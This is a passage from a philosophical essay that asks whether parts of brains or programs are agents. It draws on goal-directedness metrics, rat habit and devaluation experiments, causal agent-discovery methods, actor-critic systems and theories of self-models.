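Suppose a part turns left or right ten times. Food appears on a random side each time, and the part always turns towards it. Let the possible goals be seeking food and avoiding food, with a weight of ½ each and a 10% error rate. Then M_agent is about ½ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.174. If the only device we consider is a coin flip, M_device is ½¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, and the probability that the part is an agent is over 99%. If we also consider a reflex that turns towards the smell of food, with the same error rate, and give the reflex and the coin a weight of ½ each, M_device rises to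 about 0.175 and that probability falls to 50%.

The verdict thus depends heavily on which devices are on the list. More varied behaviour would help. In a maze, the way to the food sometimes leads away from the smell, so a device that always got there might need a separate rule for every junction, while "seeks food" stays short. If longer descriptions get less weight, the method will favour the agent description. The sorting routine provides much less evidence, because "wants a sorted list" and "compares neighbours and swaps" predict its output equally well, so only the weights could decide between them.

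A theorem by McGregor and colleagues generalises this problem. They prove that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to achieve some goal in some imagined environment, such as one where any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. The broken sorting routine, which returns its list unsorted, then counts as perfectly pursuing the goal of making one pass and swapping nothing. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, though they doubt that such contrived goals would often help to explain a real agent.

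Beliefs make a system's goals harder to identify. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and think it is on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and think it is on the right. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so identifying the right pairing requires further assumptions.

Knowing a system's goal is not always enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works for its usual patients. The AI must then choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. The paper constructs two models of the disease that fit all the earlier observations exactly. For the new patients, one model gives the treatments average scores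 of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot predict which treatment it would prefer.

Xu and Rivera try to exclude contrived goals by favouring simple ones. They compare two ways a policy (a rule for choosing actions) could arise. In the first, someone picks a goal that rewards only a few states or moves, then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. In the second, someone picks a policy at random. The policy's score is its likelihood under the first divided by its likelihood under the second. To estimate the score, they train a classifier to guess which way a policy arose. If the classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from a goal, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

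In small artificial environments with ten states, policies that stayed put scored low for goal-directedness and those that kept many states within reach scored high, as expected. The results were worse in a test with a simulated taxi. Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 of a trained policy's 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers still rated the policy about as goal-directed as before, so they missed the loss of a coherent goal, at least in that test.

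Simple rewards also can't express some real goals. Suppose a part comes to two junctions and aims to turn the same way at both. Scoring each turn separately can't capture this aim. For left-left to beat left-right, left must score higher at the second junction, but for right-right to beat right-left, right must score higher there. Abel and Ho report a general theorem of this kind about rewards that depend only on the most recent state. A measure that detects only such rewards could miss a part's goal altogether.

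### Scoring the pursuit of a given goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a particular goal and ask how well it predicts what the part does. They express the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

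MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the part's actual policy, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the part can observe when it decides, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a set of model policies, one for each achievable level of success at U. Each policy reaches its level while being as random as possible in every other way. This lets us recognise clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. We pick the model policy that best predicts the part's behaviour, and the score is how much better it predicts than random guessing does.

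Take a single choice between a better and a worse option. If the part chooses the better one with probability p, the model policy that predicts it best also does so with probability p. The score is then

log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the units are called nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

| How often the part chooses the better option | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
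| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.37 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last two rows make sense, though they look wrong at first, because the measure is meant to capture how unlikely it is that a part's choices are accidental. A part that reliably picks the worse option isn't choosing by accident. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one might prefer to give such a part a negative score.

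The score also depends on how many options are tied for best. If only one of three options is best, a part that always chooses it scores log 3 ≈ 1.10. If two are tied for best and the part always takes the same one, it scores only log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, because knowing the goal does not help predict which of the two it will take.

The sorting routine scores very high on this measure. Suppose it receives ten different numbers in random order, and its output counts as one decision among the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If U rewards only the sorted order, the routine scores log 3,628,800 ≈ 15.1 nats, the highest score possible. A mouse that always turns the correct way at a single junction scores 0.69. The broken routine scores 0 for sorting but the full 15.1 for the goal of returning the list unchanged.

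A high score means that a goal predicts the part's behaviour very well, but so does a function that the part performs reliably. To find out whether the goal belongs to the part, we still have to look at what produces the behaviour or at what happens when the usual actions stop working.

### Does the score belong to the part or the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of this kind is objective. Some of their examples concern goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. A stone cannot move, so its behaviour is as good as any other open to it. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random choices do as well as careful ones.

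MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function it has no way to affect, which may rule out the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the maze without cheese, every behaviour scores zero, so a zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, and a zero from a similarly unsuitable test of a part would be no more informative. But this is a reason to test the mouse where there is some cheese.

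It is also possible to allow for limited ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, place a system's performance on a scale from random behaviour to the best it could do with its actual capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best with its capabilities − random)

If random behaviour earns 10 points and the system is capable of earning 50, there are 40 points to gain above random. A system that earns 40 points in total has gained 30 of them, so it scores 0.75. A weak system that does its best scores 1. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this way of scoring might deal with examples like the stone. But it requires measuring capabilities separately, which may be hard for a part that never works outside the whole.

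Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. We can rule out some of these by replacing the cheese with bread or making the mouse wait, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. The same is true of people. A tennis player may never have considered whether she wants to win or to win by a wide margin, yet she is certainly an agent. We don't need to describe a part's goals in full detail to decide whether it has any.

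Rajcic and Søgaard's point about interacting agents matters most for subagents, since a part of a mind or program constantly affects other parts. They imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the smell, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Game theory can describe this, but the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

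An experimenter can avoid much of this by holding the other parts' policies fixed and treating them as the environment, which is often easy in software. The result then applies to the part's behaviour with those particular partners, and a part that looks aimless with one set may look goal-directed with another. The experimenter can report this limitation along with the score. The score is still a fact about the part, just as a car's fuel consumption on the motorway is a fact about the car.

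Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside the part brings other problems, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task each network had learned. They also cite recordings from mice, by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, in which brain activity tracks the animal's progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself.

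Other ways of looking inside a model may still work where examining raw weights failed. Arghal and colleagues examined the language model's activations, the temporary values it computes while working on a particular maze. From these they recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, as well as plans several steps ahead. The model's moves broadly fitted the map. This is much better evidence of a represented goal than a high behavioural score. However, the researchers knew what goal to look for because they had assigned it, whereas with an unfamiliar subagent we may have to guess.

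### Does a losing neuron want to win?

All of these difficulties come up in the network from the last section, where output neurons vote for actions and the most active one wins. According to Reducing Suffering, we can interpret a losing neuron in at least two ways. Its goal may be to get its action chosen, in which case it has failed, or only to report how good the action looks, in which case it has succeeded.

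MEG can help choose between these readings. Suppose the neuron can fire strongly or weakly, its action is good half the time, and strong firing raises its chance of winning equally whether the action is good or bad. A neuron that fires strongly exactly when its action is good scores 0.69 for accuracy and 0 for trying to win. For a neuron that always fires strongly, these scores are reversed. The first looks like it is reporting how good its action is and the second like it is trying to win, but a neuron stuck at full strength would get the same scores as the second.

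The mathematics of goals can make the two readings look more alike. Levine describes a tradition in neuroscience that writes a goal as a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. An animal that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and tries to get warm. A goal differs from an ordinary prediction because an agent responds to a mismatch by trying to change the world rather than by revising the prediction. We should therefore be careful about calling something an agent because it contains a probability distribution. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that larger agents consist of interacting subagents with preferences of their own, and examines in what sense probability distributions could be agents. Whether our neuron is an agent depends on what it does when the vote goes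 against it.

Reducing Suffering compares the neuron to a job applicant. An application form alone does not show whether the applicant badly wants the job or is content to let the best candidate win. We learn more if the applicant enjoys the thought of being hired and plans ways to improve the odds, or sends biscuits to the selection committee. The sabotage algorithm from the last section is like sending the biscuits, but it tells us little about the neuron alone.

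The essay applies the same reasoning to coalitions of neurons that compete to control what a brain does. Suppose someone sees a garden hose that looks a bit like a snake. One coalition pushes for fear, and another, which wins, treats the hose as harmless. If the losing coalition only proposed the interpretation "snake", it may be fair to call it a reporter. If it had already begun to raise the heart rate and train the brain to avoid such places, it looks more as if it was trying to bring about an escape. But these effects could also be automatic consequences of detecting a possible snake, just as a smoke detector may sound an alarm and close a fire door.

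It would be more telling if the coalition changed its strategy after losing in order to do better next time. One could still insist that it was happy to lose and changed its strategy for no particular reason. As the essay points out, one could also insist that a man who cries out at an electric shock and avoids the wire afterwards merely felt like doing those things. We reject that story because so much else about the man counts against it. A neuron gives us far less to go on, so we should look for several kinds of evidence:

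- Give the neuron clear evidence that its action is bad. A reporter will fire less, and a contender will keep pushing if it can.
- Let it lose repeatedly while the evidence about its action stays the same. A reporter has no reason to fire more strongly, but a contender does.
- Open another way to influence the vote, such as a connection that weakens rival neurons. A contender may learn to use it even when its own action looks poor.

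Any change must also come from inside the boundary we have drawn. If a training algorithm adjusts the neuron's connections after every loss, the neuron may come to fire more strongly, but the algorithm made that change. We could say the part adapted only if we redrew the boundary to include the algorithm.

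## Whether the part changes its means when the world changes

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) uses the example of a light switch to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. Someone who flicks the switch on entering a dark room may want light to read by, or may do this in every dark room out of habit. The two cases look alike until something changes. If the switch breaks, someone who wants to read will soon look for a torch, but someone acting from habit may go on flicking the switch for weeks.

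We can test a part for means-end flexibility by changing what its action leads to, or how much the result is worth, and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. The sorting routine does badly on this test. If its swap instruction stops working, it will find the same numbers out of order on every pass and repeat the pass forever. It never tries another method, though its repetition may look like determination.

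### Making the reward worthless

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it learns to press a lever for food. Stimulus-response theorists thought food strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so the rat needs no idea of what pressing brings. Edward Tolman and others thought the rat presses because it expects food. Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson began to test between these explanations with a method called outcome devaluation.

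In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats earned food each time they pressed a lever, and their training stopped after either 100 or 500 rewards. Adams then gave half of each group the food and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so they came to dislike the food. The other half had harmless injections and still liked it. All the rats could then press the lever again, but pressing delivered nothing. The test has to run without food because rats that dislike the food could otherwise learn during the test that pressing now has a bad result.

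Rats that had earned 100 rewards and then learned to dislike the food pressed the lever significantly less than rats that still liked it. Among rats that had earned 500 rewards, those that disliked the food pressed about as much as those that liked it. When the lever delivered food again, the rats that disliked it pressed less, regardless of how long they had trained. So the heavily trained rats did dislike the food, but this had not affected their pressing before the food returned.

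Whether rats stay sensitive to devaluation depends on more than how often they have pressed. In a further experiment, rats pressed about 500 times but earned only 100 rewards. They were still sensitive to devaluation if they did this within two days, but not if they took ten. The relation between pressing and food matters too. On a ratio schedule, each press has some chance of producing food, so faster pressing earns more. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed, so very fast pressing earns hardly anything extra. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams gave rats two sessions on one kind of schedule or the other, with 30 rewards per session. Only the rats on ratio schedules adjusted to devaluation.

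An experimenter can also make a result more valuable. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. The rats had enough salt, so the sodium made no difference to them. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the sodium group pressed more than the water group, although the lever now delivered nothing. The sodium group had evidently learned something about the result before it mattered to them.

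### Making the action useless

Another test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as good as ever but removes the rat's influence over it. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* uses a version that divides each session into periods of one second. If the rat presses during a period, it has a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet. The experimenters then add free pellets, so that a second without a press has the same 1 in 20 chance. The difference that pressing makes is

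P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press)

and it falls from 0.05 to 0. Food still follows presses as often as it did before, so a learner that just repeats whatever came before a reward will keep pressing. A learner that tracks what difference pressing makes will press less.

In a harsher version, pressing delays the food. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats to press two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each. Sugar solution then began to arrive at random, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers postponed it. The rats that had earned 120 pellets per lever learned to press that lever less, while those that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

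Contingency tests may be easier than devaluation to use on parts of a brain or program, because we don't have to make something unpleasant for a part whose likes and dislikes we don't know. We only need to guess what result the part is trying to bring about. We can then supply that result whatever the part does and see whether it stops trying.

### What a failed test shows

A rat that presses a lever for food it dislikes may not be acting from habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that the rat might be confused, might never have learned what the lever does, or might be exploring because the food has stopped coming. A small study may also fail to detect a real difference, and a group average can hide differences between individuals. In one human study, the group as a whole passed the test even though about two thirds of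 participants responded about equally for a food they still wanted and one they didn't. The other third responded more for the food they still wanted.

Heavy training does not reliably produce habits. Researchers have struggled to replicate the effect of training that Adams found on ratio schedules, and rats that learn two actions with two different rewards tend to stay goal-directed however long they train. It can also be unclear what the goal was. Regular cinema-goers are more likely than others to eat stale popcorn at the cinema. This may be a habit, but the psychologist Jan De Houwer suggests that they may think a film isn't complete without popcorn, in which case eating it serves their goal.

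Time pressure can reveal habits that other tests miss. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each of four symbols, then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Some people had practised only until they knew the keys, and others had done 4,000 trials over four days. The heavily trained people tended to press the old key when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the right one when given more time. The same person can therefore pass or fail depending on how quickly they have to act.

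So passing is much better evidence that a part is flexible than failing is that it isn't. Before we conclude that a part is inflexible, we should check that it could detect the change, had time to use the information and had some other action available.

### Two kinds of control in one brain

Goal-directed actions and habits depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral striatum, the part nearer the side of the head, in some rats and gave others a sham operation. They then trained both groups to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which usually produce habits. After devaluation, both groups ate less sugar, by similar amounts. But in the test without sugar, only the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed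 the lever less. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle, kept pressing as the sham-operated rats did.

In 2005, Yin and colleagues found that damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum leaves rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation, the opposite of the effect of dorsolateral damage. In 2006, they trained rats for ten days and then switched off the dorsolateral striatum with a drug. These rats adjusted better than untreated ones when pressing began to delay the reward. Such results can be fragile. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* reports an almost identical procedure in which ordinary rats did notice that pressing no longer brought food.

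An animal can have both kinds of control at the same time. When Coutureau and Killcross switched off the infralimbic cortex in heavily trained rats, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They had evidently kept their knowledge of what pressing brings, although it had stopped influencing their behavior. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, mice learned to press a lever on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. After devaluation, they pressed less only in the ratio setting.

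These tests measure the flexibility of the whole rat, so they don't show that it contains two subagents, one planning and one habitual, that compete to control the lever. The lesion studies show that the rat needs its dorsomedial striatum to be flexible, much as a driver needs a steering wheel to avoid an obstacle. To test the dorsomedial circuit itself, researchers would have to change what the circuit's own activity leads to. For example, they could make the activity that normally promotes lever pressing prevent it instead. If the circuit then found another pattern of activity that restored the pressing, that would be evidence of flexibility in the circuit. Researchers did not run this test in any of these experiments.

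The habit system can also adapt to some extent. Heavily trained rats press less when pressing again delivers food they now dislike, so experiencing the result can change a habit even if learning separately to dislike the food does not. The goal-directed circuit is still the better candidate for a subagent, because it uses information about results. But so far it looks more like a component the rat needs in order to be flexible than like an agent in its own right.

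### Learning with and without a model

Dolan and Dayan connect the two kinds of control with two methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and works out from these which action is best. A model-free learner keeps only a running score for each action, which it updates after every reward:

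new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

Suppose pressing a lever has always brought a pellet worth 1, so both learners score pressing at 1. Away from the lever, they then learn that pellets are now worth −1. The model-based learner recalculates the value of pressing as −1 and stops at once. The model-free learner still scores pressing at 1. In a test without food, every reward is 0, so with α = 0.1 its score falls to 0.9 after one press and about 0.48 after seven. The score would fall just as fast if pellets were still good, so a comparison with a control would show no effect of devaluation.

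This resembles what happens in the heavily trained rats, but Watson and colleagues describe a dispute about whether habits are model-free learning. Miller and colleagues argue that model-based and model-free learning both choose actions by their value, whereas a habit may form just from repeating an action often. On that view, model-free learning is already more goal-directed than habit.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents but those trained by supervised learning are not. A supervised system learns to give a better output for each input, such as the right label for a photograph. A reinforcement learner can take advantage of how its outputs affect what it encounters next, as when a chess program gives up a piece now to win later. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*,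 Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those using a model to search ahead may act for reasons.

Butlin's distinction lets a model-free part count as a minimal agent even though it fails the devaluation test. It also shows why we should ask how each part learned, not only how the whole system did. A robot might learn to cross a room by reinforcement, while its vision module learns only to label objects from examples. The robot would be an agent by Butlin's standard, but the vision module would not.

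In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose running a devaluation experiment on an AI system. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. They warn that behaviour alone would show little, because there are many ways to solve a simple task and a language model's training data includes text about habits. They would therefore also silence the pathway from cue to response, where researchers can identify one, and see whether sensitivity to the outcome's value returns. Silencing this pathway is the software counterpart of damaging a rat's dorsolateral striatum.

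### The mouse on the ice

All of these experiments begin with a suspected agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) want to find agents in a system without assuming which parts they are. They roughly define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A post by zac_kenton (2022), also titled *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

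A mouse does better. It stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are

right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

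If someone changes q to 0.1, these values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

To describe this, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. Object-level variables are what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse goes, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is (p), the mechanism for getting cheese is where the cheese tends to be (q), and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. The method then works as follows:

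1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see which mechanisms respond. Draw an arrow from the one that changed to each one that responded. For the mouse, there are arrows from p and from q to the policy.
2. Cut each object-level variable off from everything it influences, and see which of its mechanism's arrows remain. These are called terminal arrows. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from p disappears. Getting cheese influences nothing else in the model, so the arrow from q remains.
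3. Label a variable a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a decision if one arrives there. So getting cheese is the utility, the direction is the decision, and the mouse's position is only a means.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

The second step is especially useful for judging parts because it separates a part's goal from its means, whereas a list of everything the part responds to would include both.

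The test has to include a change large enough to make a different action best. If the ice gets a little more slippery, so that p falls to 0.6, going right is still worth 0.58 and going left 0.42. The mouse should still go right, and an experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that it ignores the ice. The part also needs a chance to find out about the change before it settles on a policy. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. He might use the sprinkler less if he had a type of grass that needs less water, but he can't adapt his policy to a change in the grass that happens after he has chosen the policy.

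### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat responds to room temperature but not to changes in what its switching does. If an electrician connects it to the air conditioner by mistake, it will keep cooling a cold room. So the thermostat alone is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. An engineer who knew about the wiring would have built it to switch the other way, so a system that includes the design process does adapt. In a comment on the post, Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, writes that the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He treats a spinal reflex similarly, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

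A frozen policy, one that no longer learns, can fail in the same way. Suppose programmers train a small network to play the mouse's part while q is 0.9, then freeze its connections. It always goes right. When q drops to 0.1, it still goes right and gets the cheese 30% of the time. If the programmers train it again, it will learn to go left. Only the network and its training process together adapt to the change.

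Many parts therefore pass the test if we include enough of their history. Natural selection would have shaped a kidney differently if blood had been different, but that does not give the kidney goals beyond its assigned function. Everitt suggests calling something a "proper agent" if it is agentic in itself and does not just inherit its agency from evolution, design or training. People are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This seems the right standard for judging parts, and it fits the earlier rule that any change must come from inside the boundary.

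In their post, MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may take thousands of generations to grow thicker fur. They also distinguish how fast a system adapts from how well it adapts and how many kinds of change it can handle. We can say that a habit system that needs days of new experience to adapt is more flexible than a thermostat and less flexible than a planner without deciding exactly where agency begins.

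A part with fixed connections can still be flexible. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes had fixed weights, yet it fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. It could do this because its input described the maze. One could say either that its policy never changed, because the same rule covered mazes with and without doors, or that it adapted when a maze required a key.

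Ryan Carey, another commenter on the post, raises a related objection. He says the method works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come divided this way. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replies that an appendix to the paper derives a natural division when the same situation recurs many times, and that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. That seems fair. For a brain circuit, the definition specifies which experiment to run, but we need a good model of the circuit before we can run it.

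### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In zac_kenton's one-step example, the critic produces a list of scores Q and the actor picks an action A. The action influences the state of the world S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is

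W = −(R − Y)²

which is highest when the score matches the reward.

Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 after going left and 0.7 after going right. An accurate critic scores the actions 0.3 and 0.7, so the actor goes right. The critic's utility then averages −0.21. If the critic exaggerated by scoring right at 1, its average utility would fall to −0.30.

If the two chances of reward swap while the critic is held fixed, the actor still goes right, because the score there is still 0.7, although it now gets the reward only 30% of the time. The critic's average utility drops to −0.37. If the critic can adjust, it lowers its score for going right to 0.3, and its average utility recovers to −0.21. Once it has also raised its score for going left to 0.7, the actor goes left. The actor therefore responds to the scores, which the critic adjusts to match the chances of reward.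 The algorithm finds no terminal arrows linking the actor and the critic, so it counts them as two agents with different utilities.

Neither of these agents is trying to get reward, but together they reliably get it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that a diagram with the critic as the only agent seems reasonable but wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the world or the reward. Modelling the actor as a second agent avoids this mistake, but it doesn't settle how to describe what the two are jointly trying to do.

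If we describe the system more coarsely, including only A, S and R, the algorithm finds one agent, whose utility is the reward. The critic is no longer a separate variable that we can hold fixed, so when the chances of reward swap, we see only that the system starts going left. zac_kenton expects that coarser descriptions will usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not how many agents there are. Both descriptions of the actor and critic are accurate, so a count of agents means little unless we know how coarse the description was.

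The critic also shows how much a part's goals can differ from the whole's. It resembles the output neuron that only indicates how good its action looks. If the critic gives going left a low score and the actor goes right, nothing has gone wrong for the critic, and it would be a mistake to say that it wanted to go left and lost. It would be equally mistaken to infer that the critic pursues reward because the whole system does.

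### Two players with one utility

The algorithm can also find too few agents. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one utility, but only the person knows what it is. The robot might watch a cook reach for the flour and infer that it should fetch the eggs. They make separate decisions with different information, and each could keep acting if the other left. But the mechanisms for both decisions have terminal arrows from the same utility, so the algorithm treats the cook and the robot as a single agent.

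This does no harm for some purposes, since neither the cook nor the robot has any reason to work against the other. But it would be strange to conclude that they are parts of one mind. The same problem could arise in a brain or a program whose parts share a goal. If the method finds one agent there, we can't infer that the parts are mere modules.

An experimenter could try to give the players different utilities, for example by rewarding the robot for saving electricity. If the robot starts to leave the oven off while the cook keeps turning it on, the algorithm will separate them. But this may show only that the experimenter has created a second agent, particularly if the robot had to be retrained. Bryson's question about communication offers a reason to treat the cook and the robot as two agents even while they share a utility, since they exchange only a few signals and each has to guess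 much of what the other knows.

### What adaptation reveals about the inside

A system that adapts well to enough different changes must contain information about how its world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a version of this. For almost all decision problems that meet the paper's assumptions, knowing the best policy under every change in a broad class is enough to recover the causal structure behind the utility and the probabilities that go with it.

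The proof uses the point at which the best choice switches, and the mouse can illustrate how this works. Suppose the mouse can also stay in the middle, where it gets some other cheese 60% of the time. We don't know how slippery the ice is, but we can control q. As we raise q from 0.5, the mouse stays put until q reaches 0.7 and then starts going right. At that point the two options must be equally good, so

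0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6

which gives p = 0.75. We have read the slipperiness of the ice from the mouse's choices. If the mouse had switched at q = 0.625, we would have found p = 0.9, which would mean that it was treating the ice as less slippery than it is.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue goals with several steps. If an agent does well enough at a sufficiently diverse set of such goals, one can extract a predictive model of its environment from its policy. The model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that this also holds for agents that choose partly at random, although the extracted model is worse, and that agents need to master fewer goals than the earlier proof required.

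These theorems make broad flexibility better evidence than success at a single task, because a short list of fixed responses can't produce that flexibility. We can infer much less from them about narrow parts. A circuit that controls one lever may never face enough different goals for anyone to extract a model from its behaviour. Even if we can extract a model, it may not exist as a separate component that the part consults, as it does in a model-based learner. The model can also leave out the agent itself. The one we recovered from the mouse covers ice and cheese, but contains nothing about the mouse except where it ends up.

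## Whether the part needs a model of itself

Some philosophers think a rational agent must know that it is the one acting, which requires a fuller representation of itself than the mouse on the ice has. If they are right, it is hard to see how a part of a mind could be a rational agent, since nothing in us seems to think of itself as a part. But a system can represent itself in several ways, and a part might do so in some of these ways and not others.

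### Four grades of self-model

The simplest kind of self-model is a signal that separates the effects of one's own movements from outside events. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to predict the resulting sensations. Roelofs (2017) notes in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that many psychologists trace our feeling of acting to a mechanism that compares this prediction with what we perceive. Suppose a motor turns a camera by 10 degrees and the image shifts by 12. The motor caused 10 degrees of the shift, so something else must have caused the other 2.

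To look for such a signal in a part, we can produce the same input twice, once through the part's own output and once from outside, and see whether the part responds differently. If the difference disappears when we block the copy of its output, the part was using that copy. But a speakerphone, which has no goals, also passes this test, because it subtracts the sound of its own loudspeaker from what its microphone picks up so that callers don't hear themselves echo.

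A body or state model represents the system's own shape, position or condition. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) describes a four-legged robot, built by Josh Bongard and colleagues, that works out its own shape. It makes a random movement, records its sensor readings, and generates 15 candidate models of its body that could explain them. It then makes the movement for which the candidates' predictions differ most and uses the result to improve the models. Once the candidates converge, the robot uses the most accurate one to plan how to walk. When it lost part of a leg, it revised its model and learned to limp.

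A robot could also find a limp by trying gaits until one worked, so limping alone is weak evidence of a body model. We get stronger evidence if we change a part's abilities and it drops plans that no longer suit it before trying them. However, a part's record of its own state can be very simple. Even our sorting routine has to track whether it has swapped anything on the current pass.

A part might also represent itself as having goals. A mouse can want cheese without representing that it wants cheese. We would have better evidence of self-representation if a part made plans that depend on what it will want later, like a smoker who expects to crave a cigarette after dinner and leaves the packet at the office. A chess program does something similar in a very limited sense. It predicts that it will choose the later moves its rating routine scores highest, so it predicts its own choices from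 a goal. But if a programmer arranged to replace that routine at move 20, the program would still use the old routine to predict its moves after that point.

Getting help from others is weaker evidence that an agent needs a model of itself. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that creatures without knowledge of their own minds would often fail to get others to cooperate. Winokur (2022) discusses a reply by Charles Siewert, who suggests that some creatures might be very good at showing their attitudes. A dog that scratches at the door gets somebody to open it, whether or not the dog knows that it wants to go out.

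The most demanding grade of self-model requires the concept "I", which refers to whoever is thinking or speaking, whatever else is true of them. We can test for it by giving a part information about itself without telling it that the information is about itself. Suppose a computer in a network reads that machine 7 is overheating, and slows down only after working out that it is itself machine 7. It has connected a fact about some machine with its own behaviour, and making that kind of connection is much of what we use "I" for. Producing the word is weak evidence of having the concept, since a recorded message can contain the words "I'm sorry".

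### A self-model inside a part, and a self-model of the part

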